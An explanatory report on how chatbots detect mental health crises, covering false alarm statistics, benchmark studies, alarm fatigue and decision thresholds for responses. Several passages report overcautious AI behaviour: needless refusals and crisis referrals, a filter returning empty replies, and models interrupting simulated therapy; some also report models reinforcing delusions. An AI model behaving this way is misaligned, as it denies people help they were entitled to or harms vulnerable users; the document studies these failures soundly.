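The specificity of 85% means that the layer raised a false alarm in about one safe conversation in seven. These false alarms seem to have been for harm to others, since every self-harm alarm was correct. Specificity was higher on single messages, at 98% for messages from an NVIDIA dataset and 94% for Reddit posts, so a company could truthfully advertise any of the three figures.

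Areias and colleagues also had the psychologists grade the replies. Unlike most researchers, they counted excessive replies as errors. The table gives the estimated probability of each grade.

| Reply to a real risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with the layer | Qwen alone | Qwen with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
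| Ignored the risk | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The layer mostly replaced weak replies with proportionate ones, and the share of excessive replies hardly changed. But the psychologists graded replies only in conversations where someone had found a risk, not in the safe conversations that set off the layer, where almost any crisis protocol would be excessive. This gap, which the researchers acknowledge, leaves open how much the layer would bother people who are fine.

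Accuracy did not fall as conversations got longer in this test, which seems to contradict Kalinich and colleagues. However, only 47 of the 400 conversations used to measure this had 19 or more turns, while Kalinich and colleagues inserted their statements up to 200 turns into a conversation. A simulated patient in crisis also probably gives several signs over a conversation.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

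*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that recognise a crisis also respond usefully. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also revised and extended a model's draft criteria for a good reply, producing 6,901 criteria in all. A panel of three language models then marked the replies of 25 models.

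The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, 82.5% on recognising the crisis, 70.3% on offering practical resources, 46.0% on calming the situation and 8.3% on safety disclaimers. When models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one criterion for offering resources 35.3% of the time.

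The 35.3% figure overstates the problem. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, though not always in the last reply, which was the one the panel marked. The remaining 5.5% amount to about 2% of all conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. In most of the conversations that did offer a route to help, the advice was incomplete or generic.

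All the DistressBench conversations involve a person in distress, so a chatbot that recited a full crisis script to everyone would lose no marks for false alarms. Longer replies also tend to score higher. The leading model wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 across all the models, and few people in crisis are likely to want to read that much. Adjusting the scores for length moves that model from first place to seventh.

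One model in the test returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, which the researchers attribute to a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that rewards refusals would have counted these empty replies as safe.

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a larger test of 77 model variants, using 157 simulated users and over 50,000 conversations. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the situation as a practical task. Some models still helped with creative writing when details suggested the user was writing about their own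 suicide.

Transluce also found that, apart from the banners, the companies' consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed through developer tools. If a banner fails to appear, the user may therefore lose much of the app's extra protection.

In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, Moen (2026) reports that when Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, its crisis banner appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. The banner was unreliable, but 14 cases are too few to estimate precisely how often it appears (the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 58%).

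The same study covered 60 clinical scenarios in nearly 1,000 queries. According to APN, a treatment provider, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies and sent people to emergency care unnecessarily in 64.8% of the other cases. Because both error rates are high, changing the threshold would not be enough, and the system needs to get better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases.

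Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that chatbots handled explicit risk better than unclear risk when the company Mpathic tested them in 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 clinicians. The remark in the resignation letter is unclear, so a model's score on explicit statements is a poor guide to how well it would handle it.

### Why false alarm rates are hard to measure

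Few of these tests include enough harmless conversations to measure false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark made with more than 80 mental health experts, notes that most mental health evaluations have focused on emergencies.

A miss rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. On 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot, one model given five increasingly sensitive prompts went from missing 87% of risky segments to missing none, but its false alarms also rose. A company that publishes only the share of crises its trigger catches could quickly improve that figure by rewriting the prompt.

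Measuring a very low false alarm rate also takes a very large sample. Suppose a trigger falsely fires on a share f of harmless conversations. The chance that it stays silent through n of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below f, a tester needs enough conversations for that chance to fall to 5%. This gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f), or roughly 3 ÷ f

For a rate of 0.01%, this gives about 30,000, the figure from the last section. One false alarm raises the number needed by more than half.

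| False alarm rate to rule out | Conversations needed with no false alarms | Conversations needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Published figures can hide this limit. Areias and colleagues report a specificity of 100% for self-harm, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But they measured it on fewer than 400 conversations, and zero errors in a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of 0.75%. On a general chatbot, that rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones.

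The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent and representative. Thirty thousand messages from 300 crime novelists would not be independent, because false alarms cluster by user. Test messages written by clinicians aren't representative of what ordinary users write, however many there are.

A curated test set, like a case-control study of suicide prediction, can't give the predictive value directly. F1 scores from such a set are limited in the same way because F1 also depends on the base rate. A trigger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half crises, but only 0.08 at a base rate of 0.05%.

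A company with real traffic can avoid much of this difficulty by having clinicians read a random sample of the alarms instead of 30,000 harmless conversations. If 17 of 400 alarms are real, the predictive value is about 4%. If the trigger fires on 1% of messages, the false alarm rate is also close to 1%, because nearly all of those alarms are false. Slingshot AI could have done this for the Ash banner by having its clinicians read fewer alarms than the number of conversations they read in the audit.

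Misses are much harder to find in real traffic than false alarms. With the invented trigger from the last section, a clinician reading unflagged messages at random would find one real case in about 20,000. The audit of Ash used a second detector to narrow the search, but this finds only the cases that the second detector catches. Companies therefore need curated sets to estimate sensitivity. They can estimate false alarms from their own traffic, but outsiders can't unless a company shares its data.

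### When clinicians disagree

All these rates depend on someone deciding which conversations are real cases. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In the audit of Ash, two clinicians agreed on 97% of the conversations they reviewed. Their task was easier, because they mostly had to say whether a conversation contained suicidal or self-harm content and whether the chatbot had offered resources, while OpenAI's clinicians had to judge whether a reply was good.

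Areias and colleagues found that psychologists agreed less as the question became more specific. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.79 for whether a conversation contained risk, 0.60 for whether a given message did, and 0.43 for whether the reply was proportionate. When at least two psychologists saw risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same message in only 61% of cases. The safety layer's 55% therefore looks less bad than it first seems.

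For DistressBench, clinicians tried to label each turn of the longer conversations, but their agreement was barely above chance. Rein and colleagues withdrew that part of the analysis. The clinicians also disagreed about what counted as recognition, because some wanted a reply to name the person's distress and others accepted one that showed understanding without naming it.

The rule for combining labels can change the results considerably. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist labeled it risky, because they considered a miss worse than a false alarm. Under that rule, 84% of the layer's alarms for harm to others were correct. When they required a majority, the figure fell to 55% for the same alarms. The self-harm results hardly changed, probably because the psychologists agreed more about self-harm.

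Labelling mistakes matter most when real cases are rare. Suppose clinicians label a million random messages, of which 0.05% are real crises, and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as crises. Their labels would include 9,995 false crises and at most 500 real ones. Measured against these labels, a perfect trigger would appear to miss about 95% of crises.

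## What repeated false alarms do to people

After many false alarms, people often respond to the next alarm slowly, weakly or not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that brought the problem to public attention in the United States in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

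A chatbot's false alarms can reach the staff who review them and the users who see a helpline number or get a different kind of answer. The staff are in a fairly similar position to nurses who respond to alarms, but users are not, because the alarm is about them.

### Alarms in hospitals

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. Of about 2.56 million alarms, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or roughly one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. The predictive value was therefore about 11%, which is poor but still more than twice the 4.3% of the chatbot trigger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

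Many of the correct alarms weren't useful either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. A crisis trigger can also be correct but unhelpful, for instance when it shows a helpline number for the fifth time to someone who has already called it.

Other hospital figures differ widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 15.3% of alarms were false, and another in which only 16.9% correctly signaled a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Researchers probably define false alarms differently, and the 88.8% figure covers only six kinds of rhythm alarm.

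These studies count alarms, and fewer measure how nurses respond. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites several in which more than 60% of alarms got no timely response. It also reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Neither figure shows that earlier false alarms were the cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of the research, notes that alarms from several patients can sound at once, and the nurse has to choose between them.

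The link between the number of alarms and fatigue is also less certain than the term "alarm fatigue" suggests. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that most people in the field accept the link, but they lack evidence of its size and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue simply built up with exposure, the first group should have had more of it, though a survey this small could easily miss a modest difference.

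Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The rate doesn't seem to have fallen since. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

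Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But a doctor who gets into the habit of dismissing alerts may dismiss a correct one too. Van der Sijs and colleagues list low specificity, unclear wording and needless interruptions among the causes of overrides. So a more accurate alert might still go unread if it appeared at a bad moment and didn't explain the problem.

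### Why people stop responding

One explanation for alarm fatigue is overload. A nurse who is busy with one alarm can't answer another, however much they trust it. A second explanation is learned distrust, often called the cry-wolf effect. Fewer alarms of any kind would help an overloaded nurse, while a distrustful one needs a larger share of the alarms to be true.

An experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, suggests how distrust affects people's responses to alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

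Probability matching would make staff miss many real cases at a chatbot's base rates. Suppose a million messages contain 500 real cases, and staff can't tell true alarms from false ones. If the share of alarms they respond to equals the predictive value, the number of real cases that get a response is the number that trigger an alarm multiplied by the predictive value.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases caught | Predictive value | Real cases that get a response |
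|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 450 | 4.3% | 19 |
| 100% | 99% | 500 | 4.8% | 24 |
| 45% | 99.9% | 225 | 18% | 41 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 450 | 31% | 140 |

The trigger in the third row catches half as many real cases as the one in the first row, but about twice as many real cases get a response. In practice, the loss would probably be much smaller, because reviewers can read the conversation and nobody in the experiment faced alarms that were true only 4% of the time. Still, a company that makes its trigger more sensitive but less specific could end up helping fewer people.

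People can also make the opposite mistake and keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which draws partly on work by Wickens and Dixon, this may happen when the aid's reliability is below about 75%, the level under which it makes people worse at the task.

It would be easy to read this as a rule that 75% of alarms must be true. But the same passage also gives the limit as a d′ of 1.35. This is a measure of how well a detector separates signals from everything else, whatever the base rate:

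d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector that correctly classifies 75% of signals and 75% of non-signals has a d′ of 1.35. The chatbot trigger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a d′ of 3.6, far above the limit, even though 22 of its 23 alarms are false. It gives useful information, but people who judge it by how often its alarms prove true may stop paying attention to it.

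### The evidence from tornado warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have used them to look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The study had no data on how people responded to warnings, so the explanation that the extra victims ignored them is an inference.

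Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people about their behaviour within a month of a warning. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that each increase of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. People's own impression of how common false alarms were did not significantly predict whether they acted. Nearly 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas. People may learn from false alarms without keeping count of them, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects behaviour. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

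A larger study found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in participants' counties did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act. However, the ratio averaged about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. With so few reliable warnings in the sample, the study could have missed a benefit of reliability.

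According to PreventionWeb, a University of Washington study provided the first evidence that false alarms make people less willing to follow weather warnings. But Lim and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study, by LeClerc and Joslyn, as evidence against the effect, because lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance.

Random assignment avoids the problem of comparing different places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2024), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel had people in the UK play ten rounds of a game in which they could pay to protect themselves from an extreme season. Each forecast gave a probability, and a warning appeared at 60% or above. For the first nine rounds, some participants got accurate forecasts, with 28% of warnings expected to be false, and others got forecasts designed to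 produce false alarms, with 57% expected to be false.

The second group then paid less for protection when a warning appeared. This cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the stated probability, which people still took into account. A third group, whose forecasts often failed to warn them, paid more for protection whether or not a warning appeared.

Explaining false alarms seems to help as well. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) says that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, though hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after an evacuation in Wellington, New Zealand, for a storm swell that did little damage. It recommends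 public reviews of such events so people can see why officials acted.

Together, the studies suggest a modest cry-wolf effect that depends on how much people know about the warning. This is somewhat reassuring for weather services, but it may be less so for chatbot companies, since a crisis banner usually gives neither a probability nor a reason.

### When the warning is about the user

People usually know their own state of mind better than a chatbot does, so they can recognize a false crisis message more easily than a false tornado warning, which is about something they can't see for themselves. The person with the resignation letter would know at once that the alarm was false and that their own words had caused it. They could prevent the next one by saying less, choosing other words or using another chatbot.

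In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience refusals when they seek mental health support from a chatbot. They also treated replies that steer the conversation elsewhere as refusals, and many of the refusals ended with advice to seek professional help. In August 2025, they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals.

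People in the survey rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral, and with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Across both groups, people expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). Most of the examples came from news reports and Reddit posts about bad experiences, so ordinary refusals might have scored higher. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves.

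The interviews show more clearly how a false alarm feels. One man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had given it. Another user got so many refusals from ChatGPT on religious topics that they turned to Gemini. A third, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right.

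Even a correct alarm can lead to a message the person can't use. One participant avoided 988, the US crisis line, because it had once checked her location and she was afraid the police might turn up. But a company can't just leave out the referral, because California's SB 243, as Tang and colleagues note, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis lines.

For safety, the most worrying possibility is that people at risk stop saying so. In the clearest account of this from the interviews, a professional said that when she has to report a therapy client's suicidal intent, the client may decide to tell her nothing more. She hoped that a therapist could then repair the relationship, but thought that a chatbot might not be able to. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether chatbot users disclosed less after a refusal, so this remains a plausible inference.

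A trigger misses more crises when people learn to avoid the words that set it off. Suppose 100 of the 500 people who are really in crisis do this. If the trigger still catches 90% of the other 400, it catches 360 people, so its sensitivity over all 500 falls from 90% to 72%. An old test set would still show 90%, because its messages were written before people learned to avoid those words. The company would also see fewer alarms, which it could mistake for fewer crises.

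### The ChatGPT router

In September 2025, many ChatGPT users complained about the router described earlier, which OpenAI had begun testing and intended as a mild safety measure. It could move a message on a sensitive or emotional topic from the user's chosen model to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. In the statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's Nick Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

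According to Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, paying users objected that they could not turn the router off and often could not tell when it had acted. Some accused OpenAI of secretly giving them a worse model, and one wrote that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". Users also said legally sensitive topics triggered the router.

These complaints are good evidence that the router annoyed people, but they come from users who cared enough to post. Reddit threads can't show how often the router switched models, how many switches were mistakes, or whether the replies were worse. Users who tried to work out its rules from their own chats couldn't reliably tell a switch from the normal variation in a model's answers.

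Part of the anger probably came from the router being designed to detect emotional messages, which are far more common than suicidal ones. If it switched someone grieving for a parent to a different model, it had worked as intended, but the switch could feel like a false alarm to that person.

Switching one message at a time limits each mistake to a single reply, but the chatbot's manner can then change and change back within a few minutes. The person with the resignation letter might get a careful, slightly formal answer about the second paragraph and then get the usual model again for the third. If nobody tells them about the switch, they may start to wonder whether every bland reply means another one.

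ChatGPT and other chatbots can work a gentle refusal into an ordinary answer. One of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed found these harder to recognise than flat refusals. She came to prefer the flat ones, because she could at least tell from them that something she had said was "tripping the system". Her preference fits the advice on public warnings, which is to explain why the alarm happened. However, a chatbot's explanation also shows users which words to avoid, which is harmless and even useful when they are only complaining about a job, but could also help someone hide a suicide plan.

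### Crisis messages in the middle of therapy

A misplaced crisis message may also interfere with treatment. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* with prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes more bearable. A therapist who interrupts to say that the patient is safe can undo the exercise, because the patient needs to learn that they can bear the memory without being soothed.

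Four models played the therapist in 250 moments from simulated sessions, and three other language models judged the replies. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during an exercise that didn't call for them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these, Qwen 3.5 122B for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 2. All three judges read each reply, so the same reply may be counted more than once.

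In one example, a patient was recalling the moment their car stopped spinning after a crash. The reference reply, from a model trained on the therapy, only asked for a distress rating. Gemini told the patient to notice their feet on the floor and to contact a crisis line if they couldn't keep themselves safe. In 49 other cases, it treated the memory as a current emergency. It told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

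Suhas and colleagues also tested cognitive restructuring, an exercise in which the patient examines a distressing thought and looks for a more balanced one. When they made the thoughts more severe, one model's task completion rate fell from 92% to 71%. An exercise that stops at the worst thought could upset a patient more than no exercise at all.

The paper's title goes further than its evidence. No patients took part, so the harm is inferred from what the therapy requires. The judges agreed only moderately. One gave replies an average score of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness, and another gave 0.90. The study also compared four finished models, so it can't establish that safety training caused the difference between them.

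The severity labels may have been wrong too. Suhas and colleagues report that replies got much worse at the highest level, which they define as acute suicidal ideation or self-harm. A language model placed only 6 of the 250 moments at that level. One was the hostage memory, so that model seems to have made the same mistake as Gemini.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's two flags suggest that a model can avoid most of these interruptions, but six moments are too few to show whether it would still mention a crisis line to a patient who needed one.

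## Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more real case depends on what the system does after an alarm. Doctors face the same problem when they must decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes two extremes. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it isn't very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before they start.

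Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that the formula also works for decisions other than treatment, such as hospital referral.

### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the risk is real in the case at hand. The system can respond or not, and the risk can be present or absent, which makes four outcomes. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, U₁ is the value of responding to a real case, U₂ of responding to a harmless one, U₃ of not responding to a real case and U₄ of leaving a harmless one alone. The expected values are

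responding: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

not responding: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

The benefit of responding to a real case is B = U₁ − U₃, and the cost of responding needlessly is C = U₄ − U₂. Responding is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to C, so neither needs a monetary value. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold for performing the procedure is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

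B measures how much the response helps, which can be far less than how bad the crisis is. Giving a helpline number has a small B if it rarely prevents a suicide, even though a suicide is a terrible loss.

The chatbot alarm is right 4.3% of the time. If a brief mention of support does 1,000 times as much good for someone in crisis as it does harm to someone who is fine, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, and the alarm is well above it. If notifying a relative does as much harm when it is needless as it does good when it is needed, the threshold is 50%, and the alarm is far below it.

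The 4.3% is an average over all alarms, though, so a system with calibrated probabilities should compare each message's own probability with the threshold.

### Where to set the detector

A detector that produces scores can run at many settings, each with its own sensitivity and false alarm rate. Plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With r as the base rate, the expected benefit per message at any point on the curve is

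r × sensitivity × B − (1 − r) × false alarm rate × C

Making the detector more sensitive is worthwhile as long as the extra sensitivity, divided by the extra false alarm rate, is greater than

((1 − r) ÷ r) × (C ÷ B)

The best setting is where the slope of the curve equals this number. At a base rate of 0.05%, the first factor is 1,999, so the slope should be about 2 for the brief mention and 1,999 for notifying a relative. The slope is also the likelihood ratio of a message that only just sets off the trigger. The brief mention is therefore justified when someone in crisis is about twice as likely to send the message as someone who is fine, while notifying a relative requires a ratio about a thousand times higher.

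Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a way to compare whole detectors on this basis in 2006. Their method, which *Decision curve analysis* explains, uses the threshold t twice: to decide which cases count as alarms, and to decide how heavily false alarms weigh. Among n cases,

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

Since t ÷ (1 − t) equals C ÷ B, each false alarm cancels out that fraction of one caught case. The next table applies the formula to four of the earlier triggers, for a million messages with 500 real cases. Each result is the number of real cases caught, minus that fraction for every false alarm.

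| Rule | Brief mention (B = 1,000 × C) | Notifying a relative (B = C) |
|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to every message | −500 | −999,000 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 440 | −9,545 |
| 100% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 490 | −9,495 |
| 45% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 224 | −775 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity | 450 | 350 |

When the response is a brief mention, the trigger that catches everyone ranks best, and its 9,995 false alarms together do only as much harm as ten missed cases. When the response is to notify a relative, the same trigger is far worse than having no trigger, and only the last trigger is better than none.

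A response's threshold is the probability of risk above which giving it is justified. A trigger is useful only for responses whose threshold lies between the probability of risk when the trigger doesn't fire and the probability when it does. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, that range is 0.005% to 4.3%. A response with a threshold below 0.005% is so harmless that the chatbot may as well give it to everyone. If the threshold is above 4.3%, the trigger alone doesn't justify the response.

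### A separate threshold for each response

A crisis mode that switches on several responses at once is the wrong design because it has to use one threshold for all of them. If the threshold is low enough for a kind word, the product also alerts thousands of relatives needlessly, but raising it enough for alerting relatives means that most people in crisis don't even get the kind word.

It makes more sense to order the responses by how much harm each would do in a false alarm and give each its own threshold. The ratios in this table are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for a chatbot.

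| Response | Cost to someone who is fine | Assumed B ÷ C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caring question | A few seconds, some irritation | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A crisis line | The same, and perhaps a sense of being sent away | 200 | 0.5% |
| Withholding details about methods | A legitimate question goes unanswered | 50 | 2% |
| Alerting a relative or friend | Lost privacy, a frightened family | 1 | 50% |
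| Calling the police | Possible detention, injury or death | 0.25 | 80% |

At 4.3%, the alarm justifies the first three. When the person with the resignation letter asks about sleeping tablets, the chatbot could name the usual products, leave out anything about dangerous quantities, and ask how they are doing after their remark about wanting it all to stop.

Which response does the most harm in a false alarm depends on the person. A crime novelist may hardly notice a helpline number but be stuck without the details of a poisoning. For a teenager with a violent parent, an alert to the family could be worse than a visit from the police. The threshold for withholding information also depends on what the user asks for, since few people have a harmless reason to ask about a lethal dose, while many need to know what a pharmacy sells.

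Companies already use different thresholds, though they don't publish them as probabilities. Anthropic's protocol for Claude covers both people who may be suicidal and people seeking advice on how to help someone else, which makes sense because showing a banner unnecessarily does little harm. By contrast, OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring any self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

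### What the responses do

The thresholds at the low end make sense only if asking about suicide is nearly harmless. Gould and colleagues tested the common worry that asking could plant the idea in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), a trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half got a survey with questions about suicide, and half got one without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the second reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, a difference that could easily be chance. Students with depression or a past attempt were no worse off for having been asked.

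A trial of that size can't rule out an increase of about two percentage points, which would matter a great deal if a chatbot asked thousands of people by mistake. Other studies make a real increase less likely. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 of them in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), and none had found a significant rise in suicidal thoughts. But the people in this research were answering researchers or clinicians. The studies are good evidence about whether the question is dangerous, but poor evidence about how much it would annoy someone who was using a chatbot to edit a letter.

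Less is known about the benefit of showing a crisis line. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a trial on Koko, a peer support app, with people whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services the app offered. Some users also got a short automated exchange about what was putting them off using those services. Among those who answered a follow-up some hours later, this group was 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. Fewer than half answered, and the trial did not measure suicide attempts. It still suggests that a phone number alone does little for most people who need it, and that a few more sentences can increase B with hardly any added burden.

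In an evaluation of US hotlines by Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), suicidal callers' intent to die fell during the call. The study had no comparison group, and people who call on their own may be easier to help than people who are shown a hotline banner.

Sending the police is at the other end of the scale because a visit can itself be dangerous. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore during a wellness check. The Treatment Advocacy Center, a US non-profit, estimated in 2015 that people with untreated serious mental illness were 16 times as likely as other civilians to die in an encounter with police. The estimate is rough and doesn't give the risk per welfare check, which is required for the formula. SAMHSA, which oversees the 988 crisis line, has said that fewer than 2% of calls need a connection to emergency services such as 911. Trained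 counsellors who can question the caller rarely see a reason to send someone, so a chatbot company with only a transcript should rarely do so either.

### Objections to the calculation

Any rule for responding implies some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if its designers refuse to compare the two. Many people find it offensive to weigh a death against a nuisance, and the numbers are hard to find. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that in most medical applications it is impossible to measure the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one. But giving a death infinite weight would lower the threshold for responding to zero, and the company would have to send the police to every user, even though some of those visits would kill people.

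The ratio of B to C also doesn't have to be exact. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, using the trigger is better than ignoring everyone or responding to everyone as long as B is between about 22 and 20,000 times C, so people whose estimates of the ratio differ a hundredfold can still agree to use the trigger.

Even treating a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm is less extreme than it looks. Suppose a brief mention of support prevents one death in every 100,000 real cases, and that each person saved would live another 40 years. The average benefit is about three and a half hours of life per real case, and a thousandth of that is 13 seconds. Anyone who thinks an unneeded sentence of concern is less bad for its reader than losing 13 seconds of life should accept mentioning support when the chance of a real crisis is about 1 in 1,000, or even lower.

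A harder problem is that the company sets the threshold while the user bears much of the harm from its mistakes. A missed crisis can lead to a lawsuit and bad press. A needless banner leads to neither, so a company protecting itself will show too many and treat them as harmless. It may also withhold too much, because people left without an answer rarely sue. The formula can't fix this, but it shows what to ask a company for: its threshold for each response, how often each is triggered, and how many of those alarms are real. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues similarly for openness instead of more reports to the police.

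Some adults have thought about it and say they don't want protection. They may resent even a well-founded alarm, and for them the loss of control is the main harm. C can include that loss. It adds little to C for a question or a phone number, which the user can ignore, but more for a message to a relative, which takes the decision away from the user. If someone asks the chatbot to stop mentioning helplines, C goes up and B probably goes down, so the threshold should rise for that person.

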